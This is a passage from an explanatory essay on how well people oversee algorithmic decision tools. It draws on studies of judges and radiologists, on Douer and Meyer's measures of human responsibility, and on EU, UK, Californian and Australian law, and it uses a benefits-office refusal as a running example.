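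The settings also differed. The mid-Atlantic judges generally decided from the written report before a hearing that lasted under five minutes, without speaking to the defendant or either lawyer, so they had few chances to learn anything the report left out. The city's tool had been developed and tested on local defendants. And in the trial with only one judge, that judge may happen to have been a good one.

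Finally, the mid-Atlantic study had no cases in which judges worked without the tool. Most judges made worse decisions than the tool would have made alone, but they might have done worse still without it. In tasks where the AI alone did better than people alone, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people using the AI did better than people alone but worse than the AI.

### Radiologists who count the same evidence twice

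Doctors make similar mistakes with advice from software. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from past patients. Each radiologist read some X-rays with no other information, some with the software's predictions, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. The researchers judged the readings against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists, because most chest conditions have no definitive test.

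The software was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet showing them its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average, even though they moved their estimates towards those predictions. The predictions helped when the software's confidence was very high and did harm when it was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure of themselves and hurt those who were confident. Seeing the clinical history, which the software did not have, improved the radiologists' diagnoses.

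Agarwal and colleagues identify two errors that fit this pattern. The radiologists gave the software's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came partly from the same image. In an invented example of how these errors interact, a radiologist thinks a disease is as likely as not before she looks at the X-ray. Her reading and the software's prediction then each favour the disease by 3 to 1.

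| How she combines them | Odds of disease | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| As independent evidence, at full weight | 3 × 3 = 9 to 1 | 90% |
| As independent evidence, at half weight for the software | 3 × √3 = 5.2 to 1 | 84% |
| As the same evidence seen twice | 3 to 1 | 75% |

A radiologist who gives the software half weight is too cautious if it noticed something she missed, because the correct estimate is then 90%. She is too confident if both reacted to the same shadow, because the correct estimate is then 75%. Underweighting the software would by itself only waste some of its value, but counting shared evidence twice can make her less accurate than she was without it.

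Given these errors, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that a hospital should send most cases either to a radiologist alone or to the software alone, and rarely to a radiologist who can see the software's prediction. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would go to radiologists using the software, so better training could change the answer. The officer in the benefits office could make the same mistake. When she reads a wage record that supports the model's score of 0.91, she may feel that she has confirmed the score, even though the model used the same record.

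### Automation bias and heavy caseloads

Some radiologists give software too little weight. The more familiar problem is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence should have led to a different decision. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes two forms. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. In a commission error, a person follows the system's advice even though it is wrong and other evidence contradicts it. An officer who signs a refusal with the hospital letter open in front of her makes a commission error. If she were also supposed to watch the approved claims, she would make an omission error by letting an obviously false one through because the software had not flagged it.

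Green reports that London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. In another of Green's examples, Detroit police arrested a man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. Automation bias also affects experts. According to research Green cites, training and explicit instructions to check the system reduce this bias but do not remove it.

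For a busy officer, deferring to the model can be sensible. If she signed all 3,000 refusals unread, she would be correct in 90% of cases, compared with only 80% if she reviewed each one and made mistakes in a fifth. But signing everything would also mean approving all 300 wrong refusals that she is there to catch.

A heavy caseload can also push people the other way. Raji and Liu model two ways in which a judge might stop responding to a tool. In one, the judge has limited capacity to act on high-risk warnings. The chance that the judge follows the next recommendation is then

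baseline − f(share of cases so far with a high-risk warning)

where f is a function that rises as warnings become more common. In the other, f depends on the share of cases in which the judge has seen the tool make a mistake. Raji and Liu connect this to "alert fatigue", and cite a finding that even a small number of bad warnings about sepsis can cause it in clinicians.

Fatigue may make people defer to a model more or less, depending on which response takes less effort. A doctor can dismiss a sepsis warning with a click, but acting on it means examining a patient. In the benefits office, signing takes seconds, while overriding the recommendation means reading the file and perhaps writing a justification, so a tired officer would probably sign. The studies described here do not test this directly, but it would explain why the same working conditions could lead doctors to ignore warnings and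 benefits officers to sign refusals without review.

People can also override recommendations more often in one direction than the other. Green reports that judges in several American jurisdictions often detained people despite recommendations to release them, and were often more punitive towards Black defendants than towards White defendants with the same score. The Dane County judge, by contrast, was usually more lenient than the tool. An organisation that knows only its overall override rate would miss these patterns.

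### Whether scrutiny makes reviewers more careful

Evidence from bail courts is discouraging for the idea that reviewers would defer less if they had to answer for their decisions. That might work if they defer because checking is tiring and mistakes have few consequences for them. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) examines judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, these judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and soon afterwards their decisions returned to normal. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed, so the extra deference did little to improve safety.

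*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) offers a possible explanation. Bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others, so Albright could separate the recommendation's effect from that of the rest of the case. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright finds this consistent with the idea that a recommendation reduces a judge's liability for mistakes. If someone the judge released commits a crime, the judge can point out that the tool recommended release.

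The same reasoning applies to the elections. A judge who releases someone against a recommendation to detain takes a personal risk, which is greatest just before voters decide whether she keeps her job. Following the tool is the safe choice for the judge, whether or not it is right for the defendant. In the benefits office, an officer whose manager questioned her only when she overrode the model would learn to sign off on its recommendations.

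Elections, however, are a crude kind of accountability. Voters see the occasional scandal but rarely ask a judge how she weighed the evidence in an ordinary case. An officer who had to explain a random sample of her decisions, including those in which she agreed with the software, would face a different incentive. These two studies do not test that arrangement, but they suggest that the effect of accountability depends on which decisions a forum asks about, and that more pressure by itself can increase deference.

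### What oversight policies ask of people

Many governments have nevertheless made human review their main safeguard. Green collected 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other policies from around the world on human oversight of government algorithms, and sorted them by what they prescribe.

| Approach | Policies | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made solely by software | 20 | A token human role avoids the restriction |
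| Stress that people keep discretion | 14 | People tend to override in the wrong cases |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | The policies do not define it, and its usual components rarely improve decisions |

The third group of policies, the most demanding, suggests that a reviewer should be able to disagree with the software, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information without depending on the software. Green argues that research gives little support to any of these expectations. Judges could already disagree with risk tools and often did so badly. Explanations can increase people's trust in a recommendation even when it is wrong, and in one experiment, showing people how a model worked made them worse at catching its mistakes. People who see a risk score also tend to give risk more weight than they otherwise would, often without noticing.

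He also sees a contradiction in asking staff to catch an algorithm's errors. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and judging whether a prediction is good can be harder than making one.

Green concludes that people cannot reliably do what these policies require, and most of the evidence supports him, but there are important exceptions. He mentions an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of a screening tool's errors. In the Dane County study, which came out after his article, a judge departed from a tool's recommendations in nearly a third of cases and imposed less unnecessary cash bail than the tool recommended. A tenth of the mid-Atlantic judges also outperformed their tool.

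Some changes to the task may also help. Green cites experiments in which people made better use of an algorithm when they had to record a preliminary decision before seeing its advice. In the benefits office, the officer would read the file and write down "pay" or "refuse" before the score appeared on her screen. She could not do that for 3,000 claims in 160 hours, so the office would have to send her fewer claims or hire more officers.

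## How to measure the human share of a decision

If the benefits office hired more officers, the percentage of recommendations they override could be a misleading measure of how much difference they made. Suppose an officer reviews 10,000 claims and overrides 5% of the recommendations to pay and 5% of the recommendations to refuse. If the model recommends refusing 3,000 claims, most refusals follow the model's recommendations. If it recommends refusing only 100, most refusals come from the officer's overrides, because she refuses 495 of the 9,900 claims the model recommends paying.

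*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a measure of causal responsibility, or how much the person contributed to the outcomes. Its main example is a weapon that identifies targets and involves a human operator in the decision to fire, but the same arithmetic works for benefits.

### Entropy and the officer's share

The measure uses entropy, which is a way of putting a number on uncertainty. Imagine a clerk who has to guess the result of each claim before the office announces it. If the office pays every claim, she can't go wrong, and the entropy is 0. If it refuses half of them, she can only guess, and the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two possible outcomes. When the office refuses a fraction p of claims, the entropy is

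H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A refusal rate of 30% gives 0.88 bits, and a rate of 1% gives 0.08.

Now let the clerk see the model's recommendation before she guesses. The uncertainty she still has, on average, is the conditional entropy H(Z|Y), where Y is the recommendation and Z is the outcome. Douer and Meyer define the human share as the part of the original uncertainty that remains:

Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

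If the recommendation always settles the outcome, the share is 0. If the recommendation gives no clue to the outcome, the share is 1.

Suppose for this calculation that the officer sees all 10,000 claims. The model recommends refusing 30% of them, and she follows either recommendation 95% of the time. Once the clerk knows the recommendation, she can predict the outcome with 95% confidence, which leaves 0.286 bits of uncertainty. Overall, the office refuses 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 32% of claims, which has an entropy of 0.904 bits. The officer's share is 0.286 / 0.904, or about 0.32. (It matches the refusal rate only by coincidence.)

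| What the officer does | Recommendations followed | Her share |
|---|---|---|
| Follows every recommendation | 100% | 0 |
| Overrides 1 in 100 | 99% | 0.09 |
| Overrides 1 in 20 | 95% | 0.32 |
| Overrides 1 in 5 | 80% | 0.75 |
| Tosses a coin for each claim | 50% | 1 |
| Does the opposite every time | 0% | 0 |

In practice, the office pays 7,000 claims without sending them to her. If she follows 95% of the recommendations to refuse, her share of all outcomes is only about 0.10.

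These figures count only the recommendation as the machine's contribution. The general definition also counts everything the machine observed and calculated, which can reduce the human share further. If the officer overrode exactly the refusals with scores below 0.82, anyone who knew the scores could predict every decision she made, and her share would be 0.

### Influence without care or quality

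The table shows why a high share is not necessarily a good sign. The officer who tosses a coin has complete influence over the outcomes but exercises no judgment. An officer who reads every file closely and finds an excellent model right 99% of the time has a share of 0.09, the same as one who signs 99% of the recommendations unread and overrides the rest on a whim.

The measure also ignores whether an override was correct. Two officers who each overrode 150 of the 3,000 recommended refusals would have the same share, even if one approved 150 eligible claimants and the other approved 150 ineligible ones. The override rates of the mid-Atlantic bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues give a human share of roughly 0.9 for the group, yet most of the judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it.

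In the last row of the table, the officer reverses every recommendation. She changes every outcome, but her share is 0 because the clerk could still predict each outcome from the recommendation. No real officer would behave like this, but the example shows that the share measures how unpredictable decisions are given the machine's output. This unpredictability is a good stand-in for influence only when people mostly agree with the machine or depart from it for reasons of their own.

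The measure divides influence over the outcome between only the machine and the person using it, so it counts the manager's choice of the 0.8 threshold as part of the machine's share. An officer's share of 0.09 therefore doesn't mean that people contributed only 9% of the decision.

### What the measure assumes

Douer and Meyer assume that the system is stationary and ergodic, meaning that the pattern of claims, recommendations and overrides stays the same over time and can be learned from a long enough record. This assumption fails if an officer learns the model's weaknesses or gets tired in the afternoon. Douer and Meyer suggest recalculating the share at intervals and treating the result with caution if it does not stabilize.

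The formula also assumes that the system adds no noise of its own, so all the remaining uncertainty comes from the person. If the benefits office's mail software sometimes sent the wrong letter, the formula would count those errors as part of the officer's share of the decision.

Predicting shares before anyone uses a system requires stronger assumptions. The person is assumed to be perfectly rational, to know how good the machine is, and to make the best use of both its information and their own. The person and the machine are also assumed to observe different, uncorrelated features of each case, which poorly describes an officer who reads the same wage record as the machine. The prediction also leaves out time pressure.

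Under these assumptions, the human share depends mainly on the person's ability relative to the machine's. Douer and Meyer measure ability by sensitivity, or how many standard deviations apart the two kinds of case look. The human share falls below 20% when the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the person, and is close to 0 when it is more than three times as sensitive. When the two are equally sensitive, the share is 40% to 60% if both are good and 60% to 80% if both are poor, because a poor machine gives the person little reason to change her mind.

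Disagreement about the costs of errors can raise the human share again. In one of their examples, the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator. Her share is under 10% when both use similar thresholds for action. If the two thresholds differ by a factor of more than ten, a rational operator trusts the recommendations less, and her share rises to 40% or 50%.

The operator in these examples always has the final word. Douer and Meyer also find that her share can be the same whether the weapon needs her approval to fire or fires unless she stops it, because she has the same information and the same choice. If that is right, requiring a person to take the last step does little by itself to increase her influence. But the result depends on ignoring time. An officer who has to open a file before a refusal can go out may behave differently from one who has an hour to object to it.

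### Predicted, measured and felt shares

People are not perfectly rational, so Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, compared the predictions with behaviour in two laboratory experiments. Students at Tel Aviv University played quality inspectors in a factory. Each item appeared as a rectangle. Defective items, which made up 40% of the total, tended to be longer, but the lengths of good and defective items overlapped. A red or green light showed whether a classification system had classified the item as defective, and the student then accepted or rejected it. Students gained one point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting a good item and two for accepting a defective one.

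The first experiment had 60 participants. The lengths overlapped a lot for half of them (a sensitivity of 1) and much less for the other half (2.3). Everyone worked with two systems, one with a sensitivity of 1 that classified 69% of items correctly and one with a sensitivity of 2.3 that classified 87% correctly. Participants judged 100 items with each system, and the first 50 were for practice.

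In the second experiment, 30 participants did the harder task with two systems, each with a sensitivity of 2.3. One used a threshold that suited the participants' payoffs. The other used a threshold set to avoid missing defects, but it also flagged 65% of the good items, and a red light meant only a 51% chance of a defect.

After using each system, participants rated their own contribution from 1 to 7.

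| Participant's sensitivity | System's sensitivity | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| 1 | 2.3 (second experiment) | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| 1 | 2.3, with an unsuitable threshold | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

Across these six averages, the predicted and measured shares had a correlation of 0.98, so they rose and fell together, but they could still be far apart. When participants with the harder task used an accurate system, their measured share was almost four times the prediction, and the same thing happened in the second experiment. Douer and Meyer attribute this to overconfidence. The participants' extra influence made the decisions worse. Their combined sensitivity with the system was 2.0, while the system alone had 2.3, so they would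 have done better by ignoring the rectangles and following the light. This mistake is the opposite of automation bias, and it would raise the measured human share.

Participants judged their own contributions fairly well. How much they felt they had contributed correlated at 0.94 with their measured share. However, a further analysis suggested that this feeling depended more on how good they thought the system was than on what they had contributed.

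Douer and Meyer call these ratings "subjective responsibility", but they asked participants whether they had used the system's indications, relied on them more than on their own abilities, and could have done as well without them. None of these questions was about whether the participant would deserve blame for a mistake. They asked separately whether a human aided by the system "remains responsible for the classification process". In the first experiment, participants with the harder task rated this 4.3 for the accurate system, though they rated their own contribution 2.5. Douer and Meyer rescaled the two sets of answers and emphasise that both follow the same pattern. The unscaled answers can't be compared exactly because the questions differ, but they fit the ordinary view that people can remain responsible for a process they contribute little to.

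Most participants were engineering students doing a simple task, and they learned after every item whether they were right. A benefits officer rarely gets such feedback, so the prediction could be less accurate for her share of a decision than it was for theirs.

### Looking back at one refusal

A tribunal usually reviews a single refusal, and entropy can't measure the human share of one decision because it is calculated from the pattern across many cases. An officer whose average share is 0.09 could have done all the work on one of her claims.

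*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) proposes two further measures for single events. One estimates how much of the information behind the decision came from the person, and the other how reasonable her action was, given what she knew.

In one worked example, a warning system reports a danger signal. The warning alone implies a 72% chance that the signal is real, while the person's own observation alone implies a chance of only 1%. Combining the two correctly gives 8%. This estimate is much closer to the person's 1% than to the machine's 72%, and by the formula, which compares the two distances, the person contributed just under 80% of the information.

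She ignores the warning, and the signal turns out to be real. The measure of reasonableness compares the expected payoff of what she did with that of the best available action. Missing a real signal was twice as bad as a false alarm, but the probability that the signal was real was 8%, so ignoring the warning was the better choice and gets the maximum score of 1. Anyone in her position who made the same choice would miss a real signal 8% of the time. A tribunal that looked only at the outcome, or only at her large share of the information, might blame her for a sound decision.

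The reasonableness score depends on the units used for payoffs, because it equals e raised to the power of the chosen action's expected payoff minus the best action's. Suppose an officer refuses a claim that has a 70% chance of being ineligible. If a wrong refusal costs 4 and a wrong payment costs 1, refusing has an expected cost of 1.2 and paying has one of 0.7. Her score is e^(−0.5), or 0.61. If the office writes the same costs as 40 and 10, her score becomes e^(−5), or 0.007, though the decision is the same. The score can identify the best action, but a tribunal should give little weight to how far below 1 it falls. The score also uses the decision-maker's own payoffs, so an officer who did not care about wrongly refusing people would look reasonable when she refused them.

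A simpler way to look back is to ask whether the outcome would have been different if the person had acted differently. Douer and Meyer describe a measure of this kind, the counterfactual pivotality model, which gives each participant a responsibility of

1 / (N + 1)

A person's responsibility for a decision is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before that person's action decided the outcome. Suppose three officers vote on a claim and the majority decides. If they refuse it by two votes to one, either officer who voted to refuse could have reversed the result alone, so N is 0 and each of those two has a responsibility of 1. If all three vote to refuse, one colleague would have to switch before any officer's vote mattered, so N is 1 and each has a responsibility of 1/2. These numbers can add up to more than 1, so they are not shares of a whole.

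An officer who decides alone scores 1 for every refusal she signs, because she could have paid the claim. This holds even though she follows 99% of recommendations and has an entropy share of 0.09. Both numbers can be right, because the 1 measures her power to change a single outcome and the 0.09 reflects how rarely she used that power over the month.

Douer and Meyer object that the counterfactual measure is deterministic and requires a known set of actions, so it is of little use for designing a system. They add that people and machines usually depend on each other's work, unlike separate voters. The requirement for known actions matters less in a complaint about one refusal, because the file should record them. But the officer's score of 1 does not show whether she had the hospital letter or the time to read it, which a tribunal would need to know before blaming her.

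### Stopping, choosing and being consulted

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, classify systems by what a person can change. They borrow the oracle machine from the theory of computation. It can pause, send a question to an outside source and continue with the answer. Here the outside source is a person, whose answers may be wrong or inconsistent. A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers would leave different sets of possible results. Their example is a route planner, and the table adds the benefits office.

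| Set-up | What the person can do | Route planner | Benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | Let the machine finish or stop it | Accept or reject one route | Hold back a refusal letter, but not approve payment |
| Endpoint action | Answer one real query, which settles the result | Choose from several routes | Choose between paying and refusing |
| Involved interaction | Answer several real queries, perhaps with no fixed limit | Discuss when to travel, with whom and whether to go at all | Decide which evidence to accept and what to check next, as the case develops |

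This classification describes what a person could do, while the entropy measure describes what she does, so they can rank the same people differently. An officer who can choose between paying and refusing is in an endpoint set-up even if she follows 99% of recommendations and has a share of 0.09. Another officer who could only hold refusals back, and did so half the time, would have a share of about 0.25 if the office counted "held" as an outcome. An organisation that wants to know whether its reviewers matter needs both the classification and the entropy measure.

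The set-ups are hard to tell apart. A developer could ask the officer twenty questions and ignore her answers. Even if the answers count, twenty fixed yes-or-no questions are mathematically almost the same as one choice from a list of 2²⁰ options, or just over a million, though an officer could only use the questions.

Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction because the person can bring in her own knowledge and catch problems before the machine finishes. They argue from the theory and do not test the claim on people. They acknowledge that long exchanges can tire people, let biases build up and hide the fact that many small answers barely affect the result.

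### Explaining a result and attributing responsibility

They also claim that involved interaction has an unavoidable cost. Their argument runs as follows.

1. Each real query makes the machine put part of its work into a question that a person can understand.
2. More queries therefore break one large black box into several small ones, which makes the result easier to explain.
3. More queries also create a longer chain of human and machine steps, which makes it harder to tell which step had the most effect.
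4. Therefore a system that is easier to explain makes responsibility harder to attribute, and the reverse.

The premises describe a real difficulty, but they don't establish that the trade-off is unavoidable. Chiodo and colleagues deliberately compare only the simplest and most complicated set-ups, not those in between. Suppose the benefits office's software records a named person's answer to each of three fixed questions: whether the claimant had a good reason for the missing payslip, whether the wage record belongs to her, and whether her address is current. The office can then rerun the claim with one answer changed and see whether the result changes. The record that explains the refusal also helps to show who caused it, so explanation and attribution improve together in this case.

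If two of the answers were each enough for a refusal, changing only one of them would not change the decision. The counterfactual measure can handle this case by giving each answer a responsibility of 1/2.

Rerunning the case works less well when each question depends on earlier answers. If the officer had accepted the hospital letter, the software might then have asked about her savings, and nobody knows how the officer would have answered. The problem is worse if the software adapts to the officer. For long, open-ended interactions, Chiodo and colleagues are probably right that more consultation makes causes harder to separate.

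Their claim about simple set-ups is weaker. They say that responsibility is easier to attribute when a person makes one choice at the end, since her effect on the result is clear. The officer who signed is certainly easy to find, but we learn little from her signature about what shaped the refusal. Chiodo and colleagues also warn against making such people scapegoats, so they can't treat an easily identified signer as proof that responsibility is clear.

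Any trade-off concerns only causal responsibility. The head of the benefits office can still answer for a refusal even if nobody establishes which of the officer's answers did most to cause it.

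## When the law treats human involvement as real

By Douer and Meyer's measure, an officer who signs every refusal the model recommends contributes nothing to the outcomes. Her signature can still matter in law, because several legal systems put stricter duties on decisions that software makes alone than on decisions a person makes with its help. An office that can call its refusals human decisions may therefore avoid the stricter duties.

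LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's councils on UK data protection law, distinguishes two legal roles for human review. Review helps determine whether a decision is "solely automated", and it is also something the law may require an organisation to provide. In the benefits office, the officer's three minutes with a file before the letter goes out help determine whether the refusal is solely automated. A claimant who later asks for a person to look at her case is asking for the review that the office may owe her.

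### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way, as a refusal of benefits does. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union read this right as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never invokes it.

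Three exceptions allow an organisation to automate a decision: if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or if the person explicitly consents. A benefits office would normally need an authorising law. The Court held that such a law must at least let the claimant obtain human intervention, give her side and challenge the decision.

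Article 22 therefore doesn't require a person to examine every claim. Under a suitable law, the software could send all 3,000 refusals by itself, and a person would examine only the cases of claimants who asked. If 300 asked, one officer working 160 hours a month would have 32 minutes for each case, ten times as long as she has when she signs every refusal. The other 2,700 claimants would get no human review, even though some people with good grounds for complaint never complain.

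The hospital letter contains health data. Article 22(4) forbids automated decisions based on health data unless the person has explicitly consented or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest, with suitable safeguards. An office that let software settle claims based on such letters would also have to meet this condition.

If no law authorises automated refusals, the office needs the law to treat its officer's involvement as real. The officer's signature then matters a great deal to the office, whether or not it helps any claimant.

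### When the score is already the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay loans and sells the estimates to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the proceedings as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

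If that answer had been right, OQ could have learned very little about how her score was calculated. The GDPR entitles a person subject to an automated decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". SCHUFA would not have owed her this information because it would not have made the decision. The lender could not have provided it because lenders generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates a score.

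The Court tested the score against the three conditions in Article 22.

1. There must be a decision. The Court read this word broadly enough to include the calculation of a creditworthiness score.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically.
3. The decision must significantly affect the person. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases.

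The Court concluded that a score is itself a decision under Article 22 when it plays a "determining role" in whether the person gets credit. It reasoned that treating the score as only preparation for the lender's decision would create a risk of circumventing Article 22.

This reasoning limits the legal effect of a signature. Even if a bank employee had signed every refusal, SCHUFA would still have produced the scores automatically, and the scores would still have determined the outcome of nearly every application.

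If the benefits office bought its scores from an outside company and its officer followed 99% of the recommendations to refuse, the company's position would closely resemble SCHUFA's. It is less certain how the ruling would apply if the office runs its own model. The Court stressed that its case involved three parties, and an office that holds both the model and the file can explain both. But the office could still avoid the safeguards by having an officer approve whatever the model recommends, which was the Court's other concern.

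The judgment does not specify how often a user must follow a score before the score plays a determining role. Its test, like Douer and Meyer's measure, also does not depend on how carefully the user thinks. That is reasonable if the aim is to let claimants find out how the score works, since they need this information whether or not anyone read the file. But it would be a poor test of whether the officer does her job.

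### What the Dutch regulator looks for

The officer's part matters more when the score does not itself count as a decision. Under EU guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", and oversight must be more than a "token gesture". *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), aims to make these requirements easier to apply. The authority stresses that the draft is not a checklist and that whether human intervention is meaningful depends on the circumstances of each case.

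The draft begins with what the reviewer can consider. Under the guidelines, she must take account of all relevant data, which may include facts the algorithm never received. A person might see at once that a suspiciously large payment results from a misplaced comma, or that a claimant's address is missing because it is protected. The authority warns that if the process leaves no room for such observations, the decision may still count as solely automated. The benefits officer would need to be able to open the hospital letter and, in some cases, telephone the claimant.

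She also needs to know roughly how the model reaches its results and what its numbers mean. The authority accepts that one person may not be an expert in both the algorithm and the subject of the decision, and suggests that specialists in each could work as a team. The benefits office, for example, might pair its officers with a statistician who can explain why the model gives high scores to people with irregular wages.

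The draft sets no minimum review time, because the right amount depends on the decision. Three minutes may be enough to confirm that a claimant's savings exceed a fixed limit, but it is unlikely to be enough to decide whether weeks in hospital excuse a missing document. An average of just over three minutes would therefore not prove that all 3,000 signatures were given without real review, but it would give an investigator good reason to look at the harder cases.

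Formal authority to disagree isn't enough either. In one of the draft's examples, a manager receives a warning that an employee is underperforming and sees that the software has linked it to the wrong person, but has never been told how to change anything in the system. The authority also notes that holding reviewers accountable for wrong decisions may discourage them from challenging the algorithm. That is a reason to make the office accountable for each refusal, rather than the officer personally.

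Some of the draft's other questions concern the reviewer's screen. A red risk score can suggest fraud before the reviewer has read anything, and a yes-or-no choice can remove solutions that staff used before the software was introduced. To stop review becoming routine, an organisation could mix in randomly chosen cases that the algorithm did not flag, so that reviewers cannot assume every file is suspect. The benefits office could do this with some of the 7,000 claims it now pays without review.

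The officer would probably fail this test currently. She has the power to refuse or pay, but her workload makes it hard to base her decisions on anything beyond the score. The office could pass by giving her fewer files, more information and permission to disagree with the model, even if she then agreed with it most of the time.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of situations in which solely automated decisions are allowed. Under the proposal, an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it instead. A lender would gain more from this than a benefits office, which relies on legislation rather than contracts. The proposal keeps the word "solely", so organisations outside the listed situations would still have to show that a person took a real part in the decision.

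### Oversight as a duty in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of any high-risk system, including those used to assess people's eligibility for essential public benefits. A real human decision takes a case outside Article 22(1) of the GDPR, but the benefits office could not avoid the AI Act by pointing to the officer's signature, because human involvement is part of what the Act requires.

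Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to the design of the system. Its stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the only psychological bias the Act names.

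Article 26 applies to the deployer, here the benefits office, which must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. The office would be in breach if its officer had never learned what a score of 0.91 means, and an officer with three minutes per file arguably lacks support. But the Act does not require her to change any outcomes, or even to examine each claim. The office might comply if she watched the overall pattern of refusals and could halt the system.

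These duties are not yet binding. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Some researchers doubt that either EU law requires enough. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues that both neglect the quality of human oversight and the overseer's place in the organisation's governance. An essay in Verfassungsblog (2025), a site for constitutional law, warns that the EU's many human-in-the-loop rules may create only the appearance of oversight. The Dutch draft addresses part of this criticism by covering workload and office culture, but it is guidance and creates no new duties.

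### The UK and California put the test in their rules

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, then amended it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. In the benefits office, the model profiles every claimant, and a score above 0.8 triggers the recommendation to refuse. An officer who only added her signature would have trouble showing that her involvement was meaningful.

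The Act also makes it easier to automate openly. LOTI's *Humans in the Lead*, a web page introducing the report to London's councils, says the changes are being phased in and relax some existing restrictions. Organisations can automate more significant decisions if they tell people about them, let people respond and contest the result, and provide a person who will step in. Stricter limits remain for sensitive information such as health data, so the hospital letter would still need special care.

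In 2025, California's privacy regulator adopted the most compact definition of human involvement. Its rules apply when a business uses technology to replace, or substantially replace, human decisions on matters such as loans, housing, jobs and healthcare. The technology counts as doing so unless a person knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. The regulator gave businesses that already used such technology until 1 January 2027 to comply.

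The rules cover businesses, so they would not apply to a public benefits office, but a lender with the same arrangement shows how they work. Suppose an employee signs 3,000 loan refusals a month. She has authority, and an hour's training might teach her to read the scores. The harder requirement is to review and analyse other relevant information, which she can't do if her screen shows only the score. The definition sets no minimum time and doesn't require her to disagree with the software, so an employee who studied every application and always agreed with the model would count as involved. SCHUFA's reasoning could still apply to the score in that situation.

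### Whether a decision needs a mental process

Under European and Californian law, the question is whether a person took enough part in a decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia faced the more basic question of whether there had been a decision at all. A taxpayer owed about $1.16 million, including roughly $335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the tax office to cancel the interest. After some telephone calls, an officer typed information into a template, and the system produced and sent a letter.

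The letter from the tax office said that the office agreed to accept $839,115.43 by a certain date, and that this "payout figure" included interest. Joseph Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed money and paid in full. The office later refused to cancel most of the interest. The officer testified that he had never read the letter, did not know how it came to include the sentence about interest, and had not decided anything about the interest. He had also wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to cancel so much.

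All three judges thought the letter naturally meant that the payment would settle the whole debt, even though it was about $318,000 less than Pintarich owed. He still lost, by two votes to one. The majority, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, held that a decision to cancel the interest needed both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter supplied only the outward expression. They accepted that this might seem unfair, but thought such cases would probably be rare.

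Justice Kerr disagreed. He wrote that the expectation of a human mental process behind each decision might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", since government departments already relied on automated systems to make decisions in bulk. He would have asked whether the officer's conduct fell within the agency's normal practice and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision, and on that test the letter was a decision. Kerr reasoned that the office could not have disowned a letter that the officer had dictated, received back with a mistake and signed unread, and he saw no difference when the mistake came from a template.

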